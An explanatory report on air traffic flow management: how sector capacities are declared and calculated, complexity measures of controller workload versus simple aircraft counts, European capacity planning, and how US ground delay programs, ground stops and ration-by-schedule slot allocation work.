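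The gap was largest for EDYCOHI, whose declared capacity of 33 flights was 9 below the peak-hour result and 16 below the regression. The regression figure of 49 is doubtful. The CAPAN team's own regression had given 42, and Flynn and colleagues got 49 when they refitted the curve to the team's data. They point out the discrepancy but don't explain it. Still, both methods had originally given 42, well above the declared 33. Either the simulation missed something that makes the sector hard to work, or the centre could have accepted about a quarter more traffic. If 42 flights were due to enter in each of two successive hours and the centre admitted 33 an hour, 18 would still be waiting at the end.

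A declared capacity can also be higher than the calculated one. EBMAWSL's was 50, although by the peak-hour method its controllers reached the overload threshold at 45. Of the 12 sectors for which Flynn and colleagues list a declared capacity, seven were below the peak-hour result, four were above it and one, Ruhr, was equal to it. Providers therefore do not simply subtract a safety margin from the calculated capacity.

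At Ruhr all three figures were 45. The first two came from the same simulated workloads, so their agreement shows only that the busiest hour was about as complex as the rest of the day. The strict regressions gave lower figures, 42 and 41, and the ordinary regression gave 51 when Flynn and colleagues recalculated the workload with their simplified formula.

They present the strict methods as more accurate because they bring the calculated capacity closer to the declared one. The ordinary regression differed from the declared figure by about 5.3 flights on average and the strict methods by 3.5, but the peak-hour method was closer than both, at 3.1. The argument also assumes that the declared capacity is correct, and the study had no independent measure of controller workload. If the declared capacity of 33 was too cautious for EDYCOHI, a method that came closer to it would be less accurate.

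### From entries to occupancy

Dalichampt and Plusquellec (2007), in *Hourly Entry Count Versus Occupancy Count Relationship*, compared entry and occupancy counts over three months of summer traffic in another Maastricht sector, which had an indicative capacity of 38 entries an hour. When the hourly count was 38, the number of aircraft in the sector ranged from 1 to 19. It was 10 or fewer half of the time and 14 or fewer 90 per cent of the time. They counted every flight present at any point in a five-minute window, so counts at a single instant would be somewhat lower but would still vary widely.

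A higher hourly count did not always mean a more crowded sector. Occupancy peaked at 21 in hours with about 44 entries, but stayed below 20 with 62 entries, far above the indicative capacity. Dalichampt and Plusquellec suspect that a sector can take that many flights only when they arrive evenly spaced.

They therefore proposed starting from occupancy. Experienced controllers would choose two occupancy values, one that the team can sustain and a higher one for short peaks (15 and 21 in their example). Analysts would then search past traffic for the hourly entry counts that went with occupancies in that range, which in this sector ran from 31 to 62. The range would give flow managers two hourly figures instead of one. Near the lower figure, they would judge from the flights how difficult the traffic was, and allow the higher figure only when the traffic was simple and well spaced.

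European planners have adopted much of this thinking. The European ATM Master Plan's *Short Term ATFCM Measures (STAM)* calls for an end to the rigid use of regulations based on standard capacity thresholds. Flow managers would monitor actual demand and traffic complexity, and use occupancy counts closer to the time of the flight.

Entry counts are still useful because occupancy is harder to forecast, since an error of a few minutes can move an aircraft from one peak into another. Dalichampt and Plusquellec therefore recommend using the models most sensitive to such errors only for short-term forecasts. Flights on the ground often have to be assigned delays earlier than that. EUROCONTROL has tested regulations that limit occupancy directly. The flow manager specifies the area, the period, the permitted occupancy, the duration of the occupancy count and a peak value, and can also add an ordinary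 entry limit.

### Sector configurations and staff

A declared capacity applies to a sector of a particular shape with a particular team. When a supervisor merges or splits sectors, each resulting sector needs its own figure. Suppose two sectors have a declared capacity of 40 entries an hour each and the merged sector has 45. If one team is missing and the sectors stay merged, the airspace can take 45 flights an hour. With two teams, it could take up to 80 if no flight crossed both sectors, and 40 if every flight did. The number of flights a control centre can accept therefore depends on which sectors it can open and how traffic runs through them.

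Capacity also depends on how many controllers work the sector, and CAPAN can simulate a sector with one controller or two. In Zenner's second sector, one person doing both jobs would need up to 89 seconds for the flight, compared with 53 for the executive controller when the jobs are split. The increase would probably be smaller in practice, since the planning controller seems to spend part of that time listening to calls the executive controller is already handling.

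Centres make most of these choices in the last week before operations. According to Pierre, planners use the six days beforehand to compare expected demand with available capacity and arrange the sector configurations to suit. This produces a daily plan for the network, which they revise on the day if controllers are absent, a storm develops, equipment fails or an opportunity for more capacity appears.

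### From delay targets to capacity plans

The number of controllers and sectors available in a given week depends on decisions that providers made years earlier about how many people to train and how to redraw the airspace. The European Union guides those decisions with a performance scheme, which sets targets for safety, the environment, airspace capacity and cost efficiency at the start of each period of three to five years. The capacity target is an average delay per flight. For the current period, Zenner lists 0.9 minutes in 2025, 0.7 in 2026, 0.6 in 2027 and 0.5 in both 2028 and 2029.

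The targets allow for some delay. EUROCONTROL plans for enough capacity to handle a typical busy hour without significant penalties under normal circumstances. A provider that staffed every sector for its worst hour of the year would probably have many controllers with little to do the rest of the time.

Each year, EUROCONTROL turns the targets into capacity plans in four steps:

1. It estimates the current capacity of each control centre and group of sectors with a fast-time simulation, and agrees these baselines with the providers.
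2. It forecasts how much traffic there will be.
3. It uses another simulation to estimate how the network would perform with that traffic and how much capacity it would need.
4. It uses an economic model and the delay target to work out a capacity profile, the amount each centre should be able to provide in each of the coming years.

Providers and EUROCONTROL discuss several versions of these profiles at planning meetings, then agree on and publish a medium-term plan. EUROCONTROL also forecasts delays for the next two years. This work feeds into the five-year Network Operations Plan, which EUROCONTROL's *Medium-term capacity planning* recommends as a source on each centre's plans.

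CAPAN uses what a controller can do to calculate how many flights a sector can take, whereas the yearly plan uses an acceptable delay to calculate how much capacity a whole centre needs. The delay target doesn't increase the traffic a controller can handle, so to meet the profile a provider has to recruit staff, improve its systems and procedures, redesign sectors and routes, or make better use of military airspace. It could also declare higher figures for its existing sectors, and providers have their own reasons to declare high or low.

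During the COVID-19 pandemic, traffic changed too quickly for a yearly plan, so the Network Manager began to publish a rolling outlook covering traffic for the next eight weeks and capacity for the next six, with a teleconference every Monday. Zenner describes four simulations covering 90 control centres, using configurations and capacities that the providers supply. Two use the sectors that the centres plan to open, and two use the maximum they could open. If delays are much lower in the second pair, the centres could avoid much of the delay by opening more of their existing sectors. If delays are not much lower, more staff won't help much, and the centres need new sectors, better equipment or less traffic.

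## Does an aircraft count measure a controller's workload well enough?

Ten aircraft following one another at the same height and speed, 15 miles apart, need little from a controller beyond the first call, the handoffs and regular checks. If ten aircraft are converging on one point from several directions, and some are descending, the controller has to work out which pairs would pass too close, choose an order for the aircraft, and turn or slow several of them. The FAA's alert function does not distinguish between the two situations, because it compares the number of aircraft with the sector's MAP.

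Providers allow for difficulty when they set a sector's limit. For example, CAPAN, EUROCONTROL's simulator, counts the time controllers spend on conflicts. But the limit reflects the sector's usual traffic, and on the day staff first compare it with an aircraft count. Since the 1990s researchers have tried to measure the difficulty of the traffic directly. Their measures have mostly matched controllers' workload better than the count does, but the improvement is moderate and hard to carry over to other sectors.

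### NASA's weighted sum

The best-known measure is dynamic density. It starts with the number of aircraft and adds counts of things that make traffic harder to handle, such as turns and predicted conflicts. Each count has a weight, which researchers usually fit to some measure of how hard controllers are working.

Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic Density*, described a version developed at NASA, the US space agency, which also does aviation research. They asked five current and former controllers what makes traffic difficult, and kept the factors that a computer could work out from radar tracks in real time. That left eight terms, measured every two minutes:

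- Three count the aircraft that turned by more than 15 degrees, changed speed by more than 10 knots (or 0.02 Mach) or changed height by more than 750 feet.
- Two count the aircraft whose nearest neighbour is within 5 nautical miles, or between 5 and 10.
- Three count the aircraft with a predicted conflict, according to whether the other aircraft is now within 25 miles, 25 to 40 miles away or 40 to 70 miles away.

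To test the formula, observers sat behind radar controllers in four high-altitude sectors at the Denver centre for 24.5 hours. They couldn't record everything a controller did, so they logged selected visible events, including radio calls and changes to the display. With all the weights set to 1, dynamic density explained 55 per cent of the variation in this activity on average, and the aircraft count alone explained 33 per cent. Dynamic density did better in all but one session. In another session, the count explained only 3 per cent of the variation and dynamic density explained 45 per cent.

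Laudeman and colleagues then fitted the weights to half of the data, dropped two terms that added almost nothing, and arrived at this formula:

dynamic density = 0.79 × aircraft + 2.17 × turning + 0.88 × changing height + 1.02 × neighbour within 5 miles + 1.18 × neighbour at 5 to 10 miles + 1.85 × conflict predicted at 25 to 70 miles

The ten aircraft in line score 7.9. The ten converging aircraft score about 30, nearly four times as much, if six of them turn, two change height and four have a predicted conflict with an aircraft 25 to 70 miles away.

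On the other half of the data, the fitted weights explained 50 per cent of the variation in activity, and weights of 1 explained 45 per cent. Most of the improvement over the count therefore came from including the extra terms rather than from fitting their weights.

The researchers also asked 65 controllers at the Oakland centre to weight the terms from 1 to 5. The controllers gave the highest weight, 4, to a predicted conflict with an aircraft less than 25 miles away. The fitted weight for that term was 0.10, and the researchers dropped the term along with one other. Their explanation is that converging aircraft rarely get that close under radar control. If so, the formula leaves out one of the hardest situations because controllers usually prevent it.

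Visible activity is also an imperfect measure of workload because an observer can't log thinking. In addition, most turns follow a controller's instruction, and the radio call that gives the instruction counts as activity, so the formula partly predicts the controller's actions from their results. The formula also missed some work, such as in bad weather, when nearly every pilot asked how smooth the air ahead was. Those requests kept the controller talking but didn't show up in the radar tracks.

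The terms also work by cut-offs, so an aircraft either counts or doesn't. Souza e Silva and Rodrigues (2026), in *On the airspace complexity metrics for predecessor-follower operations*, simulated one aircraft behind another at the same height for an hour. In one run the follower was catching up, and in the other it was falling behind. Dynamic density gave identical results, because the only thing it picked up was how many aircraft had changed speed. They propose a score for each pair that changes smoothly:

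pair workload = (1 / d) × (1 − s / m)

d is the distance between the aircraft, s is how fast that distance is growing (negative if it is shrinking) and m is the largest rate considered. At the same distance, a pair closing at half the maximum rate scores three times as much as a pair separating at half the maximum rate. Souza e Silva and Rodrigues have not compared the score with any controller's workload. Their criticism of the 1998 formula is a little unfair, because its value would change once the software predicted a conflict, although in a single jump.

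### What controllers said at four centres

The FAA ran a much larger test, published in 2002. In *Dynamic Density*, Kopardekar and Magyarits compared four candidate formulas, two of them from NASA, and a fifth that combined all their variables. The team took 72 half-hour traffic samples from 36 sectors at the Atlanta, Cleveland, Denver and Fort Worth centres. Seventy-two controllers and supervisors watched replays and rated the complexity every two minutes, producing over 6,400 ratings.

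The team fitted the formulas to 60 of the samples. The combined formula had a correlation of 0.62 with the ratings, and the aircraft count had 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation explained, which was 39 per cent for the combined formula and 23 per cent for the count. Some of that difference is automatic, because a formula with dozens of variables will nearly always fit the data it was built on better than a formula with one. The other 12 samples gave a fairer test, and the combined formula had smaller errors there too. Its estimates were within one point of the rating, on a scale where ratings ran from 1 to 7, in just over three quarters of the cases that could be compared.

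Traffic managers need to know about an overload an hour or two ahead, so the team repeated the analysis with forecasts up to two hours old. The original combined formula did worse than the count. After the team refitted it with the forecast's age as an extra variable, its correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.41 for the count.

Oddly, a forecast matches the ratings as well as a measurement of current traffic does, possibly because some of the variables hardly change. A sector's volume, and whether it is a high or low sector, are known long in advance and may help predict how difficult controllers will find it. If so, part of the combined formula's success came from identifying hard sectors, which a well-chosen MAP for each sector could also do.

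The formulas worked best at the Denver centre and worst at Cleveland. Kopardekar and Magyarits concluded that the formulas were probably missing something that makes Cleveland's traffic hard.

### Adding aircraft until the controller stops

Neither test could show how much traffic is too much. Researchers studied that question in a simulation at the FAA's technical centre in Atlantic City in late 2006 and early 2007, and reported the results in 2008. Twelve controllers from busy centres worked an invented sector with an assumed MAP of 21. Each run began with 5 aircraft, and traffic grew to as many as 50 aircraft after 50 minutes. The controllers rated their workload from 1 to 10 every two minutes and stopped the run when they felt they could manage no more.

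A complexity formula fitted to these ratings explained 74 per cent of their variation, and the aircraft count explained 65 per cent. Both models also allowed for the number of controllers and for whether they gave instructions by voice or by data link. The count probably did so much better than at the four real centres because the study used only one sector and its traffic rose steadily from light to overwhelming, so the count and the workload were bound to rise together.

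In most runs the controllers went past the MAP of 21 aircraft before they stopped, but they also started to make mistakes. A loss of separation was recorded whenever two aircraft came within three miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. There were no losses when the formula's complexity score was below 4, two at a score of 4, and many more from 5 upwards. The MAP corresponded to a score of about 5 on average, so it was already near the level at which losses became common.

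However, the score sometimes stayed below 4 with up to about 24 aircraft. The sector could take more than its limit without a recorded loss when traffic was simple, but 21 aircraft were too many when it was difficult. This is the strongest evidence that a limit based on complexity could be safer and less restrictive than a fixed count. But it comes from one imaginary sector with unfamiliar equipment, and lack of practice may have caused some of the losses. The controllers also differed in when they chose to stop, and in four runs a controller stopped after giving a rating of only 2, 3 or 4.

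### How much the extra terms add

The three tests used different yardsticks, but they can all be expressed as the share of variation explained:

| Test | Yardstick | Count alone | Complexity formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver, 1998 | Observed activity | 33% | 55% |
| Four centres, current traffic | Ratings of replays | 23% | 39% |
| Four centres, up to two hours ahead | Ratings of replays | 17% | 40% |
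| Simulation, 2006–07 | Ratings of own workload | 65% | 74% |

The complexity formulas outperformed the aircraft count in each of these comparisons. They still left more than half of the variation in the four-centre ratings unexplained, and the count usually accounted for a good part of the winning formula's predictive power. *On the Feasibility of Image-Based Representations for Air Traffic Complexity Estimation* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that FAA researchers Manning and Pfleiderer, in *Relationship of Sector Activity and Sector Complexity to Air Traffic Controller Taskload* (2006), found that combining complexity factors improved little on the aircraft count alone.

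Part of the unexplained variation comes from the ratings. Two people can watch the same traffic and disagree about how hard it is, and the same person may rate it differently after a long shift. No formula based on traffic alone can predict those differences, so a correlation well below 1 doesn't necessarily mean a formula is poor.

Fitted weights may also fail to transfer to other airspace. MITRE's *Dynamic Density and Complexity Metrics for Realtime Traffic Flow Management* used ratings from an FAA and NASA study to cut 41 variables down to 12 that could be forecast up to two hours ahead and made sense to traffic managers. Different variables mattered at different centres, but the differences were small enough that one general set might be adequate, at least for a while. A later simulator experiment compared several measures across two sector designs and two groups of controllers. The measure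 that predicted workload best in both cases was based on the solution space, the range of headings and speeds that would keep an aircraft clear of the others, and had no weights to fit.

The layout of the routes may explain why weights differ. *Survey of Methods to Predict Controller Workload* (Roychoudhury, Spirkovska and colleagues, 2018) describes visits to control centres where controllers explained that they simplify the traffic picture by grouping aircraft into flows and watching the few points where flows cross. Thirty aircraft on familiar routes can therefore be easier to handle than twenty scattered ones. A formula that treats every pair of aircraft alike will overstate the difficulty of a well-organised sector, and weights fitted there will be wrong for a disorganised one.

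### Why American alerts still count aircraft

Kopardekar and Magyarits suggested trying a prototype at a working facility after more simulation. No US facility later set its alerts by dynamic density. Roychoudhury and colleagues wrote in August 2018 that the FAA still judged workload in a sector only by the number of aircraft expected there, although it had considered adding other factors.

Lee and Prevot, in *Prediction of Traffic Complexity and Controller Workload in Mixed Equipage NextGen Environments*, give two reasons why dynamic density didn't suit daily operations. Several of its terms were very uncertain two hours ahead, so the forecast fluctuated. Forecasting a count requires knowing only which flights will be in the sector at a certain time, but predicting a conflict requires knowing where two flights will be to within a few miles. Staff also couldn't easily interpret the result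 or tell what to do about it. If a sector is three aircraft over its MAP, a traffic manager can look for three flights to move, but a dynamic density score of 30 doesn't suggest any particular action.

MITRE interviewed eight traffic managers, who would have used the measure, and concluded that showing several kinds of difficulty separately might be more useful than one combined score. But according to Roychoudhury and colleagues, the managers preferred a single number, partly because they were used to one and partly because they feared information overload.

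In November 2018 the FAA brought complexity into its alerts by using a workload model to set each sector's MAP. This avoids most of these problems, because the model runs on past traffic and the staff still see a count. But a sector has the same threshold on an easy afternoon as on a difficult one, unless someone changes it by hand.

Lee and Prevot tested a compromise, a modified aircraft count. It equals the ordinary count when conditions are normal and rises when, for example, the sector has more climbing flights, storms or predicted conflicts than usual. Staff can compare it with a threshold, as they do now. They tested it in a 2010 simulation of four sectors at the Kansas City centre, in which 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the aircraft could receive instructions by data link, which takes less of a controller's time than the radio.

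| Aircraft with data link | Average count | Modified count | Workload rating (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 22 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 17 | 21 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 18 | 20 | 2.6 |

Here the ordinary count was misleading, because controllers had fewer aircraft when they were working harder. This was partly due to the design, since planners rerouted flights to keep the modified count down and so let in fewer aircraft when most of them lacked data link. The modified count fell by only about a tenth as the workload rating fell by a third, and Lee and Prevot accept that the weights need more tuning. The result still shows that a count can measure workload badly if the work each aircraft brings changes and the limit stays the same.

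Britain uses a complexity formula in daily operations. *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (Henderson, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at NATS, the provider for British en route airspace, that forecasts the traffic in each sector up to four hours ahead. The tool draws a complexity line over the bars of the traffic count, so staff can see whether the traffic will be harder to handle than its volume suggests. The line is a weighted sum of simple measures such as the number of climbing aircraft, with extra points for flights on routes known to cause trouble. NATS calibrated the weights separately for each sector, so it didn't need a general formula.

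### Predictors learned from data

The newest models learn the relationship between traffic and work from large records. The 2025 British paper describes a neural network trained on three months of traffic in London Middle, a sector above London's airports where most flights are climbing or descending. The network estimates how many instructions the controller will give in the next ten minutes to the aircraft already in the sector. In a test week, its estimates were off by 1.83 instructions on average.

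Two simpler statistical methods, which treated each aircraft separately and ignored interactions, were off by 1.86 and 1.87 instructions, so the network had almost no advantage in ordinary traffic. In the busiest tenth of cases, with twelve or more instructions, the simpler methods typically fell short by nearly four instructions and the network by two, probably because the researchers had trained it on more of these cases. They also estimated how much work each aircraft was causing by removing one aircraft at a time and rerunning the network. They offer the network as a tool for research and training, and accept that the number of instructions is an incomplete measure of workload, since one well-chosen instruction can solve a hard problem.

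Kim and colleagues point out that two radar pictures with the same number of aircraft can differ in only about 1 per cent of their pixels, even when three aircraft in one of them are converging on a merging point. Their image-recognition model explained over 96 per cent of the variation in each of four measures of traffic complexity. Those measures came from a formula applied to simulated aircraft, so the result shows that the model can extract the geometry of the traffic from a picture, but not how hard a controller would find that traffic to handle.

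Henderson, De Ath and Pepper (2026), in *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions*, came closer to what a supervisor needs, a forecast 30 to 45 minutes ahead. They forecast the number of pairs of aircraft that a controller will have to watch or keep apart, in three steps:

1. From live flight data, they estimate the probability that each aircraft will be on each stretch of its route at a given minute, assuming that arrival times have a typical error of five minutes.
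2. From a year of past traffic, they work out how often two aircraft on a given pair of stretches needed the controller's attention.
3. They multiply these figures for every pair and add them up.

For example, suppose one aircraft has a 60 per cent chance of being on one stretch and another has a 50 per cent chance of being on a second. If 40 per cent of such pairs needed attention in the past, the pair adds 0.12 (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4) to the total.

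Forty-five minutes ahead, this forecast had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the number of aircraft pairs that turned out to need attention, compared with 0.55 for a forecast of the aircraft count. The comparison is biased towards the new method, because the software that supplied the past rates was also used to determine which pairs had needed attention. The test covered ten hours of one day in one sector, and the controllers on duty did not rate their workload.

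That software also shows how much local adjustment these models need. Other researchers built the original for a sector over Brussels. When two British controllers checked its choices for London Middle, they found that about a third of the aircraft it flagged were irrelevant, and that it had missed more than a quarter of the relevant ones. The team then changed the settings and added rules for the sector's climbing and descending traffic, and both error rates fell to 16 per cent. Extending the method to the rest of the London centre would require recalibrating it for other sectors.

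## How does a ground delay program hold flights back, and who bears the delay?

When forecast traffic exceeds what an American airport can take for hours, the Command Center usually runs a ground delay program, which gives each waiting flight a landing time, called an arrival slot. The airport's landing rate limits how many flights can land each hour. That rate depends mostly on runways and weather, though a shortage of controllers can lower it too.

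### Why flights wait on the ground

An aircraft at the gate burns little fuel, and no controller has to keep it apart from other traffic. An aircraft circling near its destination can wait only as long as its fuel lasts, and has to divert if the queue is too long. It also adds to the number of aircraft in the sector. If 40 flights an hour each circled for 15 minutes, they would add an average of 10 aircraft, raising the average in the earlier example from 8 to 18.

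Flow managers still want flights to circle briefly before landing. According to AVweb's *Holding Improves Efficiency?*, 5 to 15 minutes is ideal because it keeps a steady supply of aircraft ready to land. Flights rarely arrive exactly when forecast, and if every flight spent its whole delay at the gate, a late one would leave a gap in the landings that no other aircraft was near enough to fill.

The most common reason for a program is bad weather such as low cloud and poor visibility, according to the FAA's *Ground Delay Program*. Airline schedules also contribute. Ball and Vossen (2003), in *Resource Rationing and Exchange Methods in Air Traffic Management*, use the example of San Francisco to show that airlines schedule flights as if the weather will be good. If airlines scheduled for cloudy days, runways would stand idle on clear ones, so some of the delay results from using the airport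 fully in good weather.

### Setting the rate and the departure times

The Command Center starts with the airport acceptance rate, the number of aircraft the airport can land in an hour. It discusses the rate with the control facilities and airlines concerned, then sets the program's start and end times and its scope, meaning the departure airports it covers. The scope can be defined by distance from the destination or by a group of control centres. Software called Flight Schedule Monitor lists the flights due and assigns slots in order until each hour's demand matches the rate.

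A flight's departure time is its arrival slot minus its flying time. A two-hour flight that was due to land at 14:00 and receives a 14:50 slot must take off at 12:50 instead of 12:00. NBAA's *Ground Delay Program*, a guide from the American trade association for business aviation, explains that the flight can leave up to five minutes before or after that time. If it misses that window, controllers have to ask the Command Center for a new time, which can delay the flight further and leave a slot empty at the destination.

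NBAA illustrates this with an afternoon at Newark when 47 flights were due in one hour and the airport could take 32, so at least 15 had to land later. The program let in 34 flights an hour at first and 38 later, and the software moved the excess flights into later hours until there was room for them.

Under FAA policy, a flight held by a ground delay program, or by an airspace flow program (the equivalent for congested airspace), should not be delayed further, except by spacing measures that the Command Center has approved. Under the 2014 edition of the FAA's order, an airline could also use up the delay by landing at an intermediate airport, if the Command Center agreed.

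### Ground stops

A ground delay program works only if staff can forecast the landing rate and have time to act on the forecast, but a ground stop requires neither. Under the FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)*, all aircraft that meet a criterion, such as a destination, a sector on the route or a type of aircraft, stay on the ground without slots until whoever ordered the stop releases them. For a national stop, the Command Center announces when it expects to give an update and how likely an extension is.

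The FAA uses ground stops when, for example, snow or an accident closes a runway, a sector is near saturation, or a control facility can't provide its services. A facility may order a local stop if all the affected facilities are in its own area and it expects the problem to last no more than 30 minutes. It must notify the Command Center first and needs approval to extend the stop.

Ground delay programs and ground stops were both in use on one Sunday in October 2025, during a government shutdown in which controllers were unpaid and more of them were calling in sick. Fox Business' *Major US airports face ground stops and flight delays* lists delay programs at Newark and San Francisco, with average delays of 82 and 44 minutes. Boston had a ground stop because of a disabled aircraft on the runway, and Los Angeles had one reportedly caused by a staff shortage. Newark could still land aircraft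 at a reduced rate, so the Command Center could ration its slots. Boston's landing rate was much harder to predict because an aircraft was stuck on the runway.

The largest recent ground stop covered the whole country. The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026) reports that switches and routers in the air traffic network became overloaded at about 3:36 p.m. Eastern Time on 13 November 2026 and began supplying inconsistent data. Controllers shut down the affected systems as a precaution. At about 3:54 the FAA halted all departures, and it did not reopen the airspace until 8:15. AVweb's *Nationwide Ground Stop Amid ATC Communications Problems* reports that the fault affected all 22 regional control centres. Aircraft already in the air could continue and land, and the FAA handled inbound international flights case by case.

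By 8 p.m. airlines had delayed more than 10,000 flights and cancelled 5,000, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). Cancellations continued after the stop ended because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. WSKG's *What to know about flights after the US nationwide ground stop* reports that airlines still cancelled about 5.2 per cent of flights on the Sunday, compared with an average of 3.4 per cent before the stop. Officials suspected a site in Arkansas where a contractor had replaced copper wire with fibre. When the contractor turned on the router there, a problem appeared at a radar site in Texas and spread.

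A delay program would have helped little that afternoon, because the FAA could not tell how much traffic the centres could safely handle. The last nationwide stop, in January 2023, also followed a technical failure, in the system that sends safety notices to pilots. It lasted less than two hours.

### Why airlines used to keep quiet

Until 1998, the software behind ground delay programs, called Grover-Jack, gave airlines a reason not to report delays and cancellations. According to NEXTOR (1998), a group of universities that does aviation research for the FAA, Grover-Jack assigned slots based on each flight's estimated arrival time when the program was issued. If an airline reported that a flight was running late, the flight got a later slot, and the program's delay was added to the delay it already had. NEXTOR called this the double penalty. If the airline had already cancelled a flight,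 that flight got no slot, so the airline lost the landing time and got nothing in return.

Suppose eight flights are due at an airport one minute apart, from 10:00 to 10:07, and low cloud limits the airport to one landing every two minutes. The landing slots then run from 10:00 to 10:14, so the flights wait 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 minutes, for a total of 28 minutes.

Suppose the third flight, due at 10:02, has a fault that will make it six minutes late. If the airline reported this before the program was issued, Grover-Jack put the flight behind the other seven and gave it the 10:14 slot. It landed 12 minutes late, six because of the fault and six because of the program. If the airline said nothing, the flight got the 10:04 slot and missed it, and the slot went unused unless another aircraft was close enough to take it. Airlines therefore did better by not reporting delays, and the Command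 Center planned for flights that would arrive late or not at all.

The remedy came out of experiments that began in 1993, in which airlines sent the FAA live information about their operations. *Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management* (Ball, Hoffman and colleagues, 2000) describes how the FAA, the airlines and researchers then agreed on new rules at regular meetings. The first trials of this approach, called collaborative decision making, began at San Francisco and Newark in January 1998. Airlines report their delays and cancellations, and in return their operations staff see the same demand information as the Command Center.

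### Slots by timetable

The group also changed how flights get their slots, because information alone would not have removed the double penalty. Under the new rules, called ration by schedule, a flight's slot depends on its time in the published timetable. In the example, the third flight gets the 10:04 slot even if its airline has reported a delay or cancelled it.

Airlines can then make substitutions, which NEXTOR (2001) describes as each airline reassigning its flights among the slots it "owns". If one airline operates both the third and fifth flights and cancels the third, it can move the fifth, due at 10:04, into the freed 10:04 slot and cut that flight's delay from four minutes to none.

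The Command Center fills the remaining gaps by compression, which moves flights from any airline up into empty slots. Suppose the third flight's airline cancels it and has no other flights in the program. Compression moves each of the five later flights up by one slot:

| Flight | Due | Original slot | Delay (min) | Slot after compression | Delay (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | 10:00 | 0 | 10:00 | 0 |
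| 2 | 10:01 | 10:02 | 1 | 10:02 | 1 |
| 3 | 10:02 | 10:04 | 2 | cancelled | – |
| 4 | 10:03 | 10:06 | 3 | 10:04 | 1 |
| 5 | 10:04 | 10:08 | 4 | 10:06 | 2 |
| 6 | 10:05 | 10:10 | 5 | 10:08 | 3 |
| 7 | 10:06 | 10:12 | 6 | 10:10 | 4 |
| 8 | 10:07 | 10:14 | 7 | 10:12 | 5 |
| Total | | | 28 | | 16 |

The total falls by 12 minutes. Two of those are the cancelled flight's own delay, and the other ten come from compression.

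Each move is a trade, because when another airline's flight takes an empty slot, the slot's owner receives the one that flight gave up. Ball, Hoffman and Vossen (2002), in *Optimization and Mediated Bartering Models for Ground Delay Programs*, model this as bartering with the FAA as go-between. In the table, the cancelling airline ends up with the 10:14 slot after a series of trades, and it has no flight left to use that slot.

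The airline does better if it also operates the sixth flight, due at 10:05. That flight is due too late to use the 10:04 slot, so the fourth flight takes that slot. The airline gets the 10:06 slot in exchange and uses it for the sixth flight, cutting that flight's delay from five minutes to one. The seventh and eighth flights each move up one slot, and the fifth keeps its slot. Total delay is again 16 minutes, but the cancelling airline now gets four of the ten minutes that compression saves, and no flight lands later than it would have without the cancellation.

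The same trades remove the double penalty. If the third flight is six minutes late, the airline trades its 10:04 slot for the 10:06 slot, then trades that for the 10:08 slot, which the flight can use. The flight lands six minutes late because of the fault, and the program adds no further delay.

### What the new rules gained

In their 2000 assessment, Ball and colleagues counted 1,385 rounds of compression in 539 programs at 21 airports between January 1998 and July 1999. Compression cut planned delay by 12.7 per cent on average, or about 3.2 million minutes in total. Among airports with at least ten rounds, the saving ranged from 7.5 per cent at Atlanta to 18.2 per cent at Boston.

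The researchers credited only about half of that to the new system, because airlines could already swap flights among their own slots under the old one. That half was worth about $40 million at $25 a minute, a cautious industry figure at the time. The savings count only the delay that the Command Center assigned. Some flights may have left earlier but then circled for longer, and the researchers did not measure how often that happened.

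United Airlines reported saving 11,000 minutes in the first month and a half, which it valued at $3 million to $4 million. That is around $270 to $360 a minute, more than ten times the industry figure. Ball and colleagues don't explain the difference, but United may have been counting the benefit of choosing which flights to protect, since a delay costs far more when a planeload of passengers misses its connections.

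The airlines' messages gave the Command Center much earlier notice of cancellations. On average, it learned of a cancelled flight 48 minutes before scheduled departure, rather than an estimated 29 minutes after. That estimate favors the old system, because it assumes the system would have counted a missing flight as cancelled at its departure time. Departure forecasts improved less. On days with a program at San Francisco, the average error over the last six hours fell from 28.8 minutes in January 1998 to 26.0 in June 1999, and the improvement began before the trials.

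The evidence that the programs delivered aircraft at a steadier rate is weaker. An index of how closely arrivals at San Francisco followed the planned flow rose from 92.33 to 92.75 per cent, an increase the researchers thought was probably not statistically significant. Newark showed little change.

### When the forecast is too gloomy

Some flights wait on the ground hours before the bad weather is due, and they cannot get that time back if the weather never comes. Suppose the Command Center expects low cloud from 12:00 and delays two flights, both due at 13:00, by an hour. One has a five-hour trip and leaves at 9:00 instead of 8:00. The other has a one-hour trip and would normally leave at 12:00. If the cloud clears and the Command Center cancels the program at 11:30, the short flight can still leave on time, but the long one has already left an hour late.

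Ball and colleagues tracked ground delay programs that the Command Center cancelled within 30 minutes of the planned start. They had expected better information to reduce these cancellations, because staff could wait longer before committing to a program. St Louis improved greatly, which they attributed to good data from the two airlines that dominated the airport. Only some of the other five airports improved, and the new system couldn't make the weather easier to predict.

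It did make mistakes easier to correct. Before 1998 the Command Center could not change the landing rate or the length of a program once it was running, and had to use cruder measures such as adding the same delay to every flight. Now it can revise the rate when the weather changes or extend a program that is ending too soon. Airlines also gained from seeing the forecast demand themselves. On at least two occasions United used the forecast to cancel a quarter fewer flights before a program than it normally would have.

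### Who waits longest

The Command Center can avoid delaying long flights unnecessarily by exempting distant departures from a program. According to AVweb, flights already in the air and international flights generally have priority, and short domestic flights from nearby airports are the most likely to wait. But an exemption mostly moves the delay to other flights, because the landing rate stays the same. If 40 flights share 600 minutes of delay, each waits 15 minutes on average. If ten of them are exempt, the other 30 wait an average of 20 minutes.

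Passengers on a short flight may therefore wait at the gate so that a long flight can leave on time. This is practical because a short flight can wait until the forecast is more certain and leave quickly if the weather improves. It also puts more of the delay on airlines with many short routes into the airport. The FAA says it aims to assign delays equitably to all users, which can mean either making delays equal or minimizing delay that turns out to be unnecessary.

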